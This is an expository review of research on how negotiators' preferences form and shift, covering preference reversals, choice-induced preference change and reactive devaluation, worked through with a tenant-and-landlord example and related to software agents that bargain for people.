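# How preferences form and change during negotiation, and what this means for agents that bargain for people

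## What it means to have a preference before bargaining

In a negotiation, parties with different interests look for a deal that all of them will accept. Economists who model negotiation, and engineers who write software to do it, nearly always start from each person's preferences, meaning a ranking of the possible deals. They usually assume that this ranking exists before anyone makes an offer and that the talks don't change it. Some psychologists have doubted this since about 1970, because people in their experiments ranked the same options differently depending on how the experimenter asked, or on whether they were in the middle of choosing. Their doubt matters for software agents that bargain for a person (the agent's principal), since such an agent normally works from a description of what the principal wanted beforehand.

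### A flat with a lift or a balcony

Take a tenant bargaining with a landlord who owns several flats. Three things are open: the rent, whether the flat has a lift, and whether it has a balcony. Each of these is an issue, and a proposal that fixes a value for every issue is a package. A utility function gives each package a number, higher for packages the tenant prefers. Vente, Kimmig and colleagues (2020), in *The current state of automated negotiation theory*, describe a common form of it, the additive one:

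$$u(\omega)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,e_i(\omega_i)$$

Here $\omega$ is the package, $e_i$ scores its value on issue $i$, and the weights $w_i$ express how much each issue matters and add up to 1. Let the scores run from 0 to 100, and let the tenant's weights be 0.78 for the rent, 0.10 for the lift and 0.12 for the balcony. A lift then adds 10 points and a balcony adds 12. At equal rent the rent term is the same for both flats and drops out, so the tenant prefers the flat with the balcony, by 2 points. (Additivity also means that the lift is worth 10 whether or not there is a balcony. That is a simplification, and not the one at issue here.)

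Suppose the rent under discussion contributes 50 points. The flat with the lift scores 60 and the flat with the balcony scores 62. If staying in the present home is worth 55, then 55 is the tenant's reservation value, the value of the worst deal the tenant would still accept over no deal. The tenant would reject a flat with neither lift nor balcony, because it scores only 50.

The standard assumption concerns something absent from the formula. Write $h$ for the list of offers that both sides have made so far. Then, for every package and any two histories,

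$$u(\omega\mid h)=u(\omega\mid h')$$

In words, the utility of a package does not depend on the offers that came before it. The tenant may still ask for less, learn what the landlord will accept, or run out of patience. Many models include a time discount, which multiplies every utility by the same shrinking factor as the talks continue, but this lowers both 62 and 60 and never puts the lift ahead. Summarising earlier critics, Vente and colleagues add that models in which the parties exchange only proposals also usually treat preferences as fully known beforehand, which is awkward for cases such as trade union negotiations, where the parties may dispute what an outcome is worth.

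### Asking the tenant twice

Suppose the tenant says on Monday that they prefer a balcony to a lift, then says the opposite on Thursday after an afternoon of offers. This could not happen if the tenant had a fixed ranking and reported it perfectly. The reversal has three well-known explanations.

The economist Charles Plott proposed the first, the discovered preference hypothesis, in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* (Sugden, 2024) restates it as the claim that each person has coherent preferences but discovers them gradually, through practice and real incentives. On this view, Monday's answer may be a beginner's mistake. After enough flats, the answers should stop changing and should no longer depend on how the question is put.

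On the noisy view, the tenant knows the ranking but reports it with random error. With a gap of only 2 points, the tenant might say "balcony" 60% of the time. The chance of hearing the same answer twice is then 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%, whether the two questions come an hour or a month apart. Switches from balcony to lift should be as common as the reverse, and asking enough times would reveal the balcony as the favourite.

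The more radical, constructed view is that the tenant has no stored ranking of these two flats and works one out when asked, from whatever the question and the situation bring to mind. The tenant may well give the same answer to the same question in the same circumstances, but a different question about the same flats can change the answer, and most people's answers should shift in the same direction. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that if a person's preferences change between equivalent descriptions or equivalent ways of asking, no utility function represents them. This is a much more serious problem than having weights that are hard to measure.

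### The same bets, chosen and priced

The best-known evidence that people construct their preferences comes from gambling. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed 173 students pairs of bets with nearly equal expected values. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. Anyone with a single utility function should put the higher price on the bet they chose. Yet every time they had chosen the safe bet, 127 of the 173 students put a higher price on the long shot. The opposite reversal was rare, and 144 students never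 priced the safe bet higher after choosing the long shot.

Lichtenstein and Slovic used a small model to test whether carelessness could explain the inconsistency between choices and prices. Suppose the probability of truly preferring the safe bet is $p$ in both tasks, and that people misreport at one rate when choosing and at another when pricing. The observed proportions then determine $p(1-p)$, which cannot exceed 0.25. The first experiment gave 0.295, and two further experiments also gave values above 0.25. The model comes closest at $p=0.5$, where the two kinds of inconsistency should be equally frequent, but in the first experiment they made up 42.5% and 3.1% of the responses.

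The first experiment involved no real gambling. In the third, 14 students played for money on a roulette wheel, answered every question three times, and heard their earlier answers before giving the last one. Six still reversed every time they could, and five did so sometimes. Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed an interview with one of the students, who chose a 35-in-36 chance of 400 points over an 11-in-36 chance of 1,600 all three times. He priced the long shot at 500, 650 and 550, and the safe bet at 400 each time. Random error is unlikely to explain why he chose the safe bet all three times but always priced the long shot higher.

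Such a person could, in principle, be exploited. At the prices he last gave, he would buy the long shot for 550 points, swap it for the safe bet he prefers, and sell that for 400, losing 150 points each round without playing either bet. The experimenter explained this to students who would not change their answers. Of the 11 interviewed, six had already changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed once they saw how they could lose points this way, and two refused to change anything.

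Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that a person pricing a bet starts from the amount they could win and doesn't lower it enough to account for the odds. A person choosing between two bets has no such starting point. One student said that his assessment of the long shot, when he considered it on its own, "changed because it wasn't being compared with something".

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott wrote in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) that they had designed their experiments to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics. They expected stronger incentives and tighter controls to eliminate or at least reduce the reversals, but the reversals persisted. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic reported finding them among patrons of a Las Vegas casino too. In *The causes of preference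 reversal* (1990), Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman attributed most of the effect to how people were asked for their preferences, and above all to people's tendency to overprice the long shots.

That diagnosis makes the noisy view more plausible than the 1971 numbers suggest. In *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, Loomes and Pogrebna (2015) inferred each bet's value to a person from repeated choices between the bet and sure sums of money. Measured this way, most reversals disappeared and the rest were small. When the same people stated prices directly, reversals were common again. People seem to have fairly stable, though noisy, preferences between whole options, and to make up a number when asked for one. The tenant may be fairly good at choosing between two flats but poor at saying how many points a lift is worth.

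The evidence for the discovered view is more mixed. Braga and Starmer (2005), in *Preference Anomalies, Preference Elicitation and the Discovered Preference Hypothesis*, describe an interpretation in which anomalies like these are errors in stated preferences and leave standard theory intact. The students who corrected themselves under questioning fit that interpretation, although an experimenter was pressing them. *Preference Discovery* points to laboratory choices that grew steadier with feedback. But Sugden recalls experiments he ran with colleagues in which violations of standard theory often survived repeated experience with real incentives. He also reports an objection from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman that Plott keeps the assumption of rationality by calling it latent whenever behaviour does not display it. Even if Plott is right, most people negotiate a tenancy only a handful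 of times in their lives, so they get little practice that could help them discover their preferences about flats.

### Valuations that move during a choice

Choices alone also provide evidence against a pure noise account. In *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making*, Zylberberg, Bakkour and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the choices of 30 people between pairs of snacks. Some pairs came up twice in a session, and the further apart the two presentations were, the less often people made the same choice. If people were making independent errors around a fixed value, the rate of repeated choices would stay constant, like the tenant's 52%. Something was drifting, although a drift in hunger or mood would produce the same pattern.

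The experiment closest to the tenant's position, short of an actual negotiation, involved a choice between two jobs. Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak (2004), in *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction*, asked 80 students how desirable they found various commutes, offices, holidays and salaries, and how much each issue mattered to them. The students then saw two job offers. Splendor offered a short commute and a private office but less pay and little holiday, while Bonnie's Best offered more pay and holiday but a long commute and a cubicle. The researchers placed one firm in a lively part of town and the other in a dull one, and swapped the locations for half the students. Location decided most choices, but the students also changed their ratings of the commute, office, holiday and salary to favour the job they picked, even though location had no bearing on any of these.

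A second experiment with 80 more students dropped the location difference and checked when the ratings changed. A rumoured takeover gave the students a reason to hold off deciding, and they rated everything again before stating even a preliminary leaning. On a scale from −1 to 1, where lower numbers favour Bonnie's Best, the average desirability score of those who went on to choose that firm moved from −0.07 at the start to −0.22 before the decision and −0.27 after it. Among those who chose Splendor, the score went from 0.06 to 0.07 to 0.11, too small a change to be reliable. So the evidence that valuations move before commitment comes from only one of the two groups. The researchers explain it as a two-way process in which the ratings influence the decision and the emerging decision influences the ratings until they fit together.

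The overall pattern was stronger when they multiplied desirability by importance, which is nearly the additive utility function above. The tenant's growing inclination towards the balcony might widen its lead over the lift from 12–10 to 14–9. On this evidence, it would not put the lift ahead, because the students' initial preferences grew stronger and did not reverse.

The change is also short-lived. Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008), in *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, repeated the job choice and found that the ratings had returned to their starting level after a week. In a second experiment, the ratings in three of four groups had returned within 10 to 15 minutes. The paper notes that some of the rise and fall could come from the wording, because only the questions at the moment of decision named the firm ("At Bonnie's Best…"). In Lee and Holyoak's (2023) *Transient Value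 Refinements During Deliberation Facilitate Choice*, 178 participants rated snacks singly before and after choosing, and some also rated both snacks in a pair while choosing. The ratings had already spread apart by the time people reported a choice, and afterwards they went only part of the way back. A change in the questions cannot explain the spread that remained, because the format was the same before and after.

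None of these people was bargaining, since they had no opponent and made no offers. The students choosing jobs also had nothing at stake. Curhan, Neale and Ross studied the separate question of whether offers themselves change valuations, which they called dynamic valuation.

### When the tenant starts asking for the lift

The question is harder in a negotiation, because a tenant who switches from the balcony to the lift may still have the same preferences.

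In a changed valuation, the tenant knows the same facts about the same two flats but now likes the lift more, say 13 against 12. Only this case violates the standard assumption.

The tenant may instead have changed their belief about the package after hearing that the balcony overlooks a motorway. A quiet balcony is still worth 12 to them, but this flat does not have one. Braga and Starmer distinguish learning about one's circumstances from learning about one's own tastes, and only the second is a change in valuation. In practice, beliefs and valuations can change together. In *The Emergence of Coherence Over the Course of Decision Making*, Simon, Pham and colleagues (2001) gave students a libel case to judge and found that the students' views on the arguments, including disputed facts, shifted towards one side before they reached a verdict. Similarly, a tenant who starts to value the lift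 more might come to believe that the balcony is noisier than it is.

The tenant can come to make the same request because of a changed belief about the landlord's limit, even if the 12 and the 10 stay the same. Suppose the tenant can make one last proposal, and thinks the landlord would accept the balcony flat with probability 0.3 and the lift flat with probability 0.8. If the tenant has a fallback worth 55, proposing the balcony flat is worth 0.3 × 62 + 0.7 × 55 = 57.1 on average, and proposing the lift flat is worth 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 55 = 59, so the tenant asks for the lift flat while still preferring the balcony flat.

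A bluff changes only what the tenant tells the landlord. For example, the tenant may praise the lift so they can "give it up" later for a lower rent.

An experimenter can separate these by giving people all the facts at the start, asking for their ratings in confidence, and asking which flat they would take if they could have either. To account for noise, the experimenter also needs a comparison group that answers the same questions without negotiating in between. Asking the tenant "have you changed your mind?" is a poor substitute. *Positive Illusions* (2005) reports two year-long studies in which graduating students looking for work believed their preferences had been more consistent than their earlier answers showed.

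## Why negotiators come to like the offers they make and accept

A tenant who proposes the balcony flat has chosen it from several possible proposals, has told the landlord in person, and may then have to argue for it. Curhan, Neale and Ross examined whether making a proposal leads people to like it more. They also looked at proposals that people accepted and at those the other side made.

### The student loan experiment

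In *Dynamic Valuation*, the working paper behind the 2004 journal article, Neale, Ross and Curhan (2002) had pairs negotiate the terms of a student loan face to face, with one person playing the student and the other a financial aid officer. They report that participants' liking rose for the proposals they offered and for those they finally accepted. Officers liked a proposal less after the student had made it, but students showed no such drop when the officer made one.

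This could matter to the tenant, who starts with 62 points for the balcony flat, 60 for the lift flat and 55 for staying put. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that proposing a flat adds 3 points to the tenant's score for it, and that receiving a flat as an offer takes 3 points off. If the tenant proposes the balcony flat and the landlord counters with the lift flat, the scores become 65 and 57, and the gap between them grows from 2 points to 8. Another drop of 3 would put the lift flat at 54, below the 55 for staying put, and the tenant would turn down a deal they would have taken at the start. Coming to like a proposal more after accepting it has the opposite effect, because it gives people less reason to back out.

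The prediction about received proposals came from reactance theory, which holds that people push back when they feel that someone is restricting their freedom to choose. It is not obvious why only the officers pushed back. The reason could be that the student needs money the officer controls, that the student asks and the officer grants, or that people bring to each role their own ideas of how such a person behaves. An experiment with only these two roles can't separate such explanations. But the result counts against any simple rule that people value a proposal less whenever it comes from the other side.

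The researchers also varied whether people rated the proposals in advance and whether they could talk briefly before the first offers. These changes affected the shifts in liking, how often people reached agreement and, according to the working paper, how satisfied they were with the settlement. Asking negotiators for their ratings may therefore not be a neutral measurement, since it can change how they respond to later offers.

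### Discomfort, or drawing conclusions from one's own behaviour

Two psychological theories predict that people will come to like what they have offered or accepted. One is Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance (1957), which says that people feel discomfort when their thoughts clash. A tenant who has asked for a flat with a balcony may have given up one with a lift, and "I asked for this flat" clashes with "I will be carrying shopping up four flights of stairs". The tenant can't easily take back the offer, but can decide that the balcony is lovely and the stairs are good exercise. *Does choice change preferences?* (Alós-Ferrer and Granic, 2021) describes the theory in terms of trade-offs, where the discomfort arises because the chosen option has some bad features and the rejected one has some good features. According to the theory, people then raise their opinion of the chosen option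 and lower their opinion of the rejected one without noticing.

In Festinger and James Carlsmith's best-known experiment, which didn't involve bargaining, students did some boring tasks and then agreed, for $1 or $20, to tell another person that the tasks were interesting. Afterwards, those who got $1 rated the tasks more highly than those who got $20. They argued that $20 was a good enough reason to tell a small lie, but students who lied for $1 had no such excuse and reduced their discomfort by deciding that the tasks weren't so dull.

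Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, from 1967, explains this kind of change without relying on discomfort. Bem argued that when people have only a vague idea of what they like, they infer it from their own behaviour, as they would for a stranger. Alós-Ferrer and Granic illustrate this with a shopper who remembers buying a brand of shampoo and concludes that she must like it, having forgotten that it was on offer that day. Negotiation gives people plenty of chances to make this mistake, because so many offers are tactical. The tenant may ask for the flat with the lift only because the landlord is more likely to agree to it. A week later the tenant may remember asking for it but forget why, conclude that lifts matter to them after all, and so really value the lift more than before.

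The theories differ on who should be most affected. If people infer their tastes from their behaviour because they have nothing better to go on, a tenant who carefully compared the two flats beforehand should shift less. If discomfort causes the shift, that tenant should shift at least as much as others, because they know exactly what they gave up. When Simon and colleagues studied job offers, some of the students' ratings had already moved before the students committed themselves. Neither theory fits this finding neatly, and dissonance theorists usually place the change after the decision.

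Gimpel, in *Endogenous Preferences in Multi-Issue Bargaining*, notes that Curhan, Neale and Ross concentrated on these two mechanisms and left out loss aversion, which could also make valuations depend on past offers. He still allows that something like dissonance may occur after a deal. He cites data from Inspire, an online negotiation support system, in which 60.2% of agreements were inefficient by the preferences people had stated beforehand, meaning another package would have made one side better off and neither worse off. When the system proposed such improvements, only 20.8% of negotiators were willing to accept them. Gimpel attributes this to preferences having changed during the talks, but notes that people may also have stuck to their agreement to avoid admitting they could have done better, or may not have wanted to start negotiating again.

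### Choosing an offer and defending it

Corinne Bendersky and Jared Curhan noticed that psychologists produce dissonance in two different ways, either by making people choose between options that are about equally good or by getting them to justify a position they don't hold. Negotiators usually do both, because they select an offer and then give reasons for it. So if they come to like their own offers more, the cause could be the selecting, the reasons or both.

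In two studies reported in *Cognitive dissonance in negotiation* (2009), Bendersky and Curhan measured the effect of choosing an opening offer and the added effect of justifying that choice. Choosing an offer was enough to raise people's valuation of it, and justifying it raised the valuation further. On this evidence, a tenant who spends ten minutes explaining to the landlord why 900 is fair for the balcony flat should come to like that offer more than one who just emails "I'd like the balcony flat at 900".

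The extra effect of justification can occur without discomfort. Someone who argues for a balcony looks for good things about balconies, and will probably think of breakfast in the sun before traffic noise. If those merits are real and the tenant had overlooked them, the higher rating may be the better one. The higher rating is a problem if the tenant would have found equally good arguments for the lift but never had to look for them.

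### How a fixed preference can look like a change

The most serious objection to this research is statistical. Much of the evidence that choosing something changes how much people like it comes from the free-choice paradigm, which the psychologist Jack Brehm introduced in 1956. People rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. They typically rate the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower, a pattern psychologists call the spreading of alternatives. In 2010 Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed that this pattern can appear even when nobody's preferences have changed.

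Suppose the tenant rates packages from 1 to 10. The balcony package is worth 7 to them and the lift package 5, but their ratings are slightly noisy, and on the first day both get a 6. The tenant then has to choose, and takes the balcony package, which is worth more to them. The next time they rate the packages, the ratings happen to be accurate, at 7 and 5.

| Package | Actual worth | First rating | Choice | Second rating | Apparent change |
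|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balcony | 7 | 6 | chosen | 7 | +1 |
| Lift | 5 | 6 | rejected | 5 | −1 |

The usual measure of spreading subtracts the rejected item's change from the chosen item's change:

$$(7-6)-(5-6)=2$$

The two-point gap existed before the balcony was chosen, but the first ratings didn't capture it. The choice reflected the gap and the second ratings captured it, so choosing the balcony appears to have created it.

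The illusion grows as choices follow preferences more closely. If the tenant picks the better package 80% of the time, the expected spread is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−2), or 1.2. If the tenant chooses by tossing a coin, the expected spread is zero, because the chosen package is as likely to be the one worth 5 as the one worth 7.

Chen and Risen's argument assumes only that ratings are right on average but imprecise, and that choices depend at least partly on what people like. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated the procedure to see how much of the classic evidence these conditions could reproduce. In each of 10,000 runs, ten simulated participants rated 80 items on a ten-point scale, chose between items they had rated equally, and rated all the items again. Their true preferences never changed. In the main version, random error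 with a standard deviation of about one point affected both their ratings and their choices.

The chosen items still came out ahead on the second rating. More awkwardly for dissonance researchers, the details also matched their theory, which says that rejecting something good or choosing something bad should cause discomfort. A choice between one liked and one disliked item, which should cause little discomfort, produced no noticeable spread. When both items were attractive, most of the spread came from the rejected item's rating falling, and when both were unattractive, most of it came from the chosen item's rating rising. Chance can produce the same pattern. If two items both get a 9, both ratings were probably too high by luck and will tend to fall, but the rating of the item the person really prefers will fall less.

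Psychologists had often used the comparison between hard and easy choices as a control. It doesn't help here, because the experimenter learns almost nothing from an easy choice that the first ratings hadn't already shown.

### Which negotiation results are at risk

A negotiator also rates, chooses and rates again, so the objection carries over to offers, but not equally to all of the findings.

The artefact applies most directly to offers people make. The tenant proposes the balcony package partly because they like it. If a researcher compares that package with others the tenant rated equally at the start, or adjusts for the starting ratings, the calculation above applies exactly. Bendersky and Curhan's result about choosing an opening offer is vulnerable to the artefact because testing for this kind of dissonance requires options of nearly equal value, for which the artefact is largest.

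But suppose the researcher follows the packages the tenant chose without matching them to others. If the errors in the first ratings had nothing to do with the choice, the tenant will have rated some of the chosen packages too high and others too low, so their average rating should stay the same. If a passing enthusiasm for balconies both raised the first rating and led to the choice, the rating should fall later. A rise in liking for one's own offers is therefore harder to dismiss as rating error than a gap that opens between packages with equal first ratings.

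If people don't rate the packages before negotiating, a tenant who rates their own offer highly at the end may have offered the package they already liked best.

Accepted offers raise the same issue, because accepting is also a choice. But someone who accepts is often choosing between one proposal and no deal, perhaps with little time left, so their decision may be weaker evidence of how they would rank that proposal against the others. That would make the artefact smaller. However, people have usually learned something by the time they accept. A student who accepts a loan after twenty minutes' discussion may rate it higher just because they understand its terms better than they did at the start.

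The artefact can also affect ratings of the other side's offers, even though the person rating them did not pick them. This happens when the other side's choice is related to what the recipient likes, and in bargaining the two are usually closely related. Suppose a loan officer rates two packages at 6, but they are really worth 7 and 5 to the officer. If the student's interests are opposed to the officer's, the student will tend to propose the package worth 5. The officer later rates it 5, and seems to have devalued it because the student proposed it. If both sides would like the same package, the error goes the other way. This could account for some of the drop among the loan officers, but the students faced the same conflict of interest and showed no drop. The artefact alone could explain both results only if the students' first ratings were more accurate, or if the officers' proposals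 were less closely related to what the students wanted.

The artefact is less of a problem for Bendersky and Curhan's finding about justification. It should inflate the results about equally for people who only choose an offer and people who choose one and defend it, so comparing the two groups should remove most of it. Some may remain, because people who know that they will have to defend a choice may choose more carefully, and less random choices produced a larger artefact in Izuma and Murayama's simulations.

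### What is left after correcting for it

Chen and Risen showed that researchers couldn't tell from the usual experiment whether choices change preferences, not that choices have no effect. They added a group that rated everything twice before choosing. The later choice couldn't have affected those ratings, so any spread in this group must be an artefact, which the experimenter can subtract. The group did show a spread. In Chen and Risen's first study, people who chose after the first rating and before the second showed no reliable extra spread. When the researchers made the choice more important and meaningful, some extra spread appeared, but it fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06).

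Tali Sharot and colleagues told participants that they were choosing between two holiday destinations, which would appear on a screen for two thousandths of a second. The screen actually showed a nonsense string of letters, so the choice could not reflect where participants wanted to go. They still gave higher ratings afterward to the destinations they believed they had chosen. Their ratings did not change when a computer chose for them.

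The job-choice experiment by Simon and colleagues has a similar safeguard, although its purpose was different. The researchers decided which firm got the lively location, so the job a student took depended largely on that choice and much less on how the student felt about commutes or cubicles. The shift in the students' ratings is therefore good evidence that weighing a package can change how people value its separate issues.

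Not every attempted repair works. Carlos Alós-Ferrer and colleagues took two equally rated items and, rather than ask people to choose between them, paired one with something better, so that people would reject it, and the other with something worse, so that people would choose it. Izuma and Murayama point out that these choices still reveal something about preferences, particularly as Alós-Ferrer's team dropped the cases in which people did not choose as expected. The ratings still spread apart when the team put those cases back in, which supports a real effect but gives no good estimate of its size.

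Izuma and Murayama combined four studies that properly corrected for the artefact and found an effect of 0.26 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.42). An earlier review of 18 studies had put the effect at 0.61. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) pooled 43 studies with corrected designs and a total of 2,191 participants. It found an effect of 0.40 (interval 0.32 to 0.49) and no sign that selective publication explained it.

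The two estimates are compatible, since their intervals overlap, but the later one deserves more weight because it draws on many more studies. It still depends on the corrections having worked, and some have turned out to be less effective than they looked. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.40 means that a person who chooses between the two ratings will show a larger spread than a person who chooses after both about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. An experimenter could easily miss an effect of that size in a small study of negotiators.

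### Choosing between lotteries for money

Ratings are also an odd measure for an economist to rely on. Alós-Ferrer and Granic complain that psychologists have mostly asked people to rate vaguely described things, such as a holiday destination identified only by name, and to make choices with no consequences. They wanted to test whether making one real choice would change the next.

In their experiment, people first chose between a target lottery and one that was clearly better or worse. One target gave a 32% chance of £4.70 and otherwise £1.50. The alternative might be the same lottery with a 27% or a 37% chance of the larger prize. Nearly everyone took the better lottery, so by picking the alternative at random, the researchers could in effect randomize whether a person chose or rejected the target, without deceiving anyone. Each person then chose between the target and a new lottery, which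 for the target above was a 38% chance of £3.70 and otherwise £1.70. Each person made two choices for each of eight targets, and at the end the computer played out one of the sixteen choices for real money.

If choosing a lottery makes people like it, those who had chosen the targets should have picked them more often the second time than those who had rejected them. The first group picked them 6.05 times out of eight on average, and the second group 6.02 times. The analysis covered 586 people and excluded anyone who ever took the plainly worse lottery. Alós-Ferrer and Granic registered the experiment in advance and concluded that any effect is too small for economists to worry about when they study choices under risk.

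The test is well designed but not quite as strong as the averages suggest. The plan called for 650 people in the analysis, to give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2, but fewer remained after exclusions. Four of the eight final choices were also so easy that between 86% and 98% of people picked the target whatever they had done before, which left little room for an increase. In the four harder pairs, the target's share was 72% among people who had chosen it before and 71% among those who had rejected it, then 63% and 60%, 47% and 47%, and 58% and 55%. These differences could easily be due to chance, but they don't rule out a small effect on hard choices.

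More importantly, choices like these may not resemble offers. Someone who takes a 32% chance of £4.70 over a 27% chance of the same prize gives up nothing, so they have no reason to feel discomfort, and they learn nothing about their own tastes because anyone would choose the same. Alós-Ferrer and Granic set out to test whether the bare act of choosing changes preferences, and they say that the effect of choices with trade-offs remains an open question in economics. A tenant who proposes a flat with a balcony and no lift is making a trade-off, and has to judge what the balcony is worth without a stated probability or prize. Such judgements are probably easier to sway. The lottery result may be a better guide for the rent, which is a plain sum of money.

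### Arguing for a position without believing in it

Bendersky and Curhan's justification effect is closer to the experiment with the boring tasks, where people had to speak up for something they did not believe, a method psychologists call induced compliance. This method avoids the free-choice artefact because the experimenter decides what people have to argue for, but it has had problems of its own. For *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (2024), David Vaidis and colleagues repeated a classic induced-compliance experiment in 39 laboratories. Some participants wrote an essay against their own view after the researchers had stressed that they were free to refuse, others wrote one with little sense of choice, and a third group wrote about something neutral.

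People who had argued against their own view ended up closer to the position they had defended than people who wrote a neutral essay did. If discomfort about their own behaviour drove this change, those who felt free to refuse should have shifted more, because they had no one else to hold responsible. They did not shift significantly more than those who had little choice.

That counts against dissonance as the explanation, and nearly as much against self-perception, since an essay that someone had to write is weak evidence of what they think. It is less of a problem for the claim that arguing for something changes people's minds. Perhaps thinking up the arguments causes the change, in which case it would not matter whether the tenant had wanted the balcony in the first place or had asked for it as a bluff.

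## Why negotiators discount what the other side offers

The tenant also has to judge proposals knowing that they came from the landlord. Lee Ross, one of the researchers behind the student loan experiment, had been studying since the 1980s what he called reactive devaluation, in which people value a proposal less because the other side made it.

This could happen in several ways. The tenant may dislike the landlord, and so dislike whatever the landlord suggests. The tenant may want the other flat more because the landlord is holding it back. Or they may reason that a landlord who gives something up readily probably knows something that makes it less valuable. A tenant who reasons this way can turn down the offer without changing their mind about lifts or balconies.

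### One disarmament plan, three authors

In the mid-1980s, Constance Stillinger and colleagues asked passers-by in the San Francisco Bay Area about a nuclear disarmament plan. The United States and the Soviet Union would immediately halve their long-range weapons, then get rid of the rest, along with their short-range ones, by shortly after 2000. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had proposed this plan, but few Americans had noticed, and the researchers left out anyone who had heard of it. They told some people that the plan was Gorbachev's, some that it was President Reagan's, and some that it came from a group of strategy analysts.

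*Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (Ross, 1995) reports that 90% of those who thought the plan was Reagan's considered it even-handed or favourable to the United States, compared with 80% of those who thought it was the analysts' and 44% of those who thought it was Gorbachev's. Most of the gap therefore came from marking down the opponent, although Reagan's name couldn't have raised the share much above the analysts' 80%. The statistical artefact that affects research on people's own offers can't explain this result, because the researchers chose which author each person was told about and the plan was always the same.

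Those passers-by probably knew little about missiles and may have used the author's name as a shortcut. Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002), in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, studied people who lived with the conflict. Israeli Jews rated a real Israeli peace plan lower when told it came from the Palestinians than when told it came from the Israeli government. In a second study, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs both rated a Palestinian plan lower when they believed the other side had written it.

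People can also discount a proposal from political opponents within their own nation. When the researchers attributed a proposal to Israel's government, which was dovish at the time, both Arab participants and Jewish hawks saw it as relatively bad for their own people and good for the other side, even though the government was the hawks' own. Jewish doves did not see it that way. The hawks' ratings would look the same whether they disliked the dovish government or expected it to give too much away.

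In a more recent paper, *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022) varied the stated author of a proposed trade plan between the United States and China. Some people judged the plan alone, some discussed it as equals in an online chatroom, and some advised a leader who made the final decision. People again discounted the adversary's plan, and neither kind of discussion significantly reduced the bias. Each group heard of only one author, so its members could not see how people rated the same plan when they thought someone else had written it.

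Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, gave the same task to the language model GPT-4o, with profiles of survey respondents to imitate. For people deciding alone, the simulated answers matched the human effect in direction and statistical significance. This suggests that the pattern can be predicted from written text, but it isn't a replication in people and doesn't help explain why they discount the other side's offers.

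The effect is therefore fairly easy to find between political adversaries, but some writers have made it sound universal. In *Bounded Awareness*, Bazerman and Chugh write that negotiators tend to "reactively devalue any concession that their opponent makes", citing Curhan, Neale and Ross. "Any" is too strong, because the students in the loan experiment did not devalue the officers' proposals.

### The plan on the table and the plan held back

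Ross and Stillinger's *Barriers to Conflict Resolution* (1991) describes a second kind of devaluation, in which an offer loses appeal compared with an alternative the other side could have offered. Students at Stanford University were campaigning for the university to sell its shares in companies that did business in South Africa under apartheid. The researchers described two compromises to students. Under the "specific divestment" plan, Stanford would immediately sell its shares in companies that dealt with the South African military or police. Under the "deadline" plan, it would set up a committee and, if apartheid was still in place two years later, sell all its shares in companies doing business in South Africa.

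People were less likely to rank a plan as the bigger concession when they expected the university to adopt it. When the researchers told one group that the university was about to adopt the deadline plan, 85% ranked specific divestment as the bigger concession. When they told another group that the university was about to adopt specific divestment, only 40% ranked it as the bigger one. In a third group, which had no reason to expect either plan, 69% did.

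This is a large effect, but the students were judging which plan was the bigger *concession*, and that depends partly on how much the side making it gives up. If the trustees are willing to adopt the deadline plan, they presumably aren't giving up much (perhaps they expect the deadline to slip). A student could conclude this without changing their mind about which plan would do more against apartheid.

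Stanford later did announce a partial divestment, and the researchers had students rate several plans before and after the announcement. The university's plan became less popular, while an alternative it had not adopted, investing more in companies that had left South Africa, became more popular. The students were reacting to a real decision by the other side, much as the tenant would be. But every student could have heard the news, so the researchers had no comparison group that missed it. Students had presumably also heard plenty of criticism of the plan by the time they rated it again.

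This early work also found that people rate a proposal lower when one side puts it forward alone than when both sides work it out together, according to *Reactive Devaluation as a Barrier Against Amicable Construction Dispute Settlement* (Li, Chow and Cheung, 2019). Li, Chow and Cheung explain that a one-sided concession leads the recipient to believe there is always more to bargain for. This belief about the other side's limit is often correct.

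### How an offer can lower a term's worth

Suppose the landlord could offer to freeze the rent for three years. The freeze is worth 10 points to the tenant if local rents are about to rise and 2 if they are about to fall. The tenant thinks the two are equally likely, so the freeze is worth 6 points on average.

The landlord owns several flats and follows the market. The tenant thinks that the landlord would offer a freeze with probability 0.3 if rents were about to rise, because it would then be expensive, and with probability 0.9 if they were about to fall. Now the landlord offers it. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the freeze is worth 10 becomes

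$$P(10\mid \text{offer})=\frac{0.5\times 0.3}{0.5\times 0.3+0.5\times 0.9}=0.25$$

and its expected worth is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2 = 4. The offer has cut the freeze's value by a third, yet the tenant would still give it 10 points in a rising market and 2 in a falling one. Only the odds have changed.

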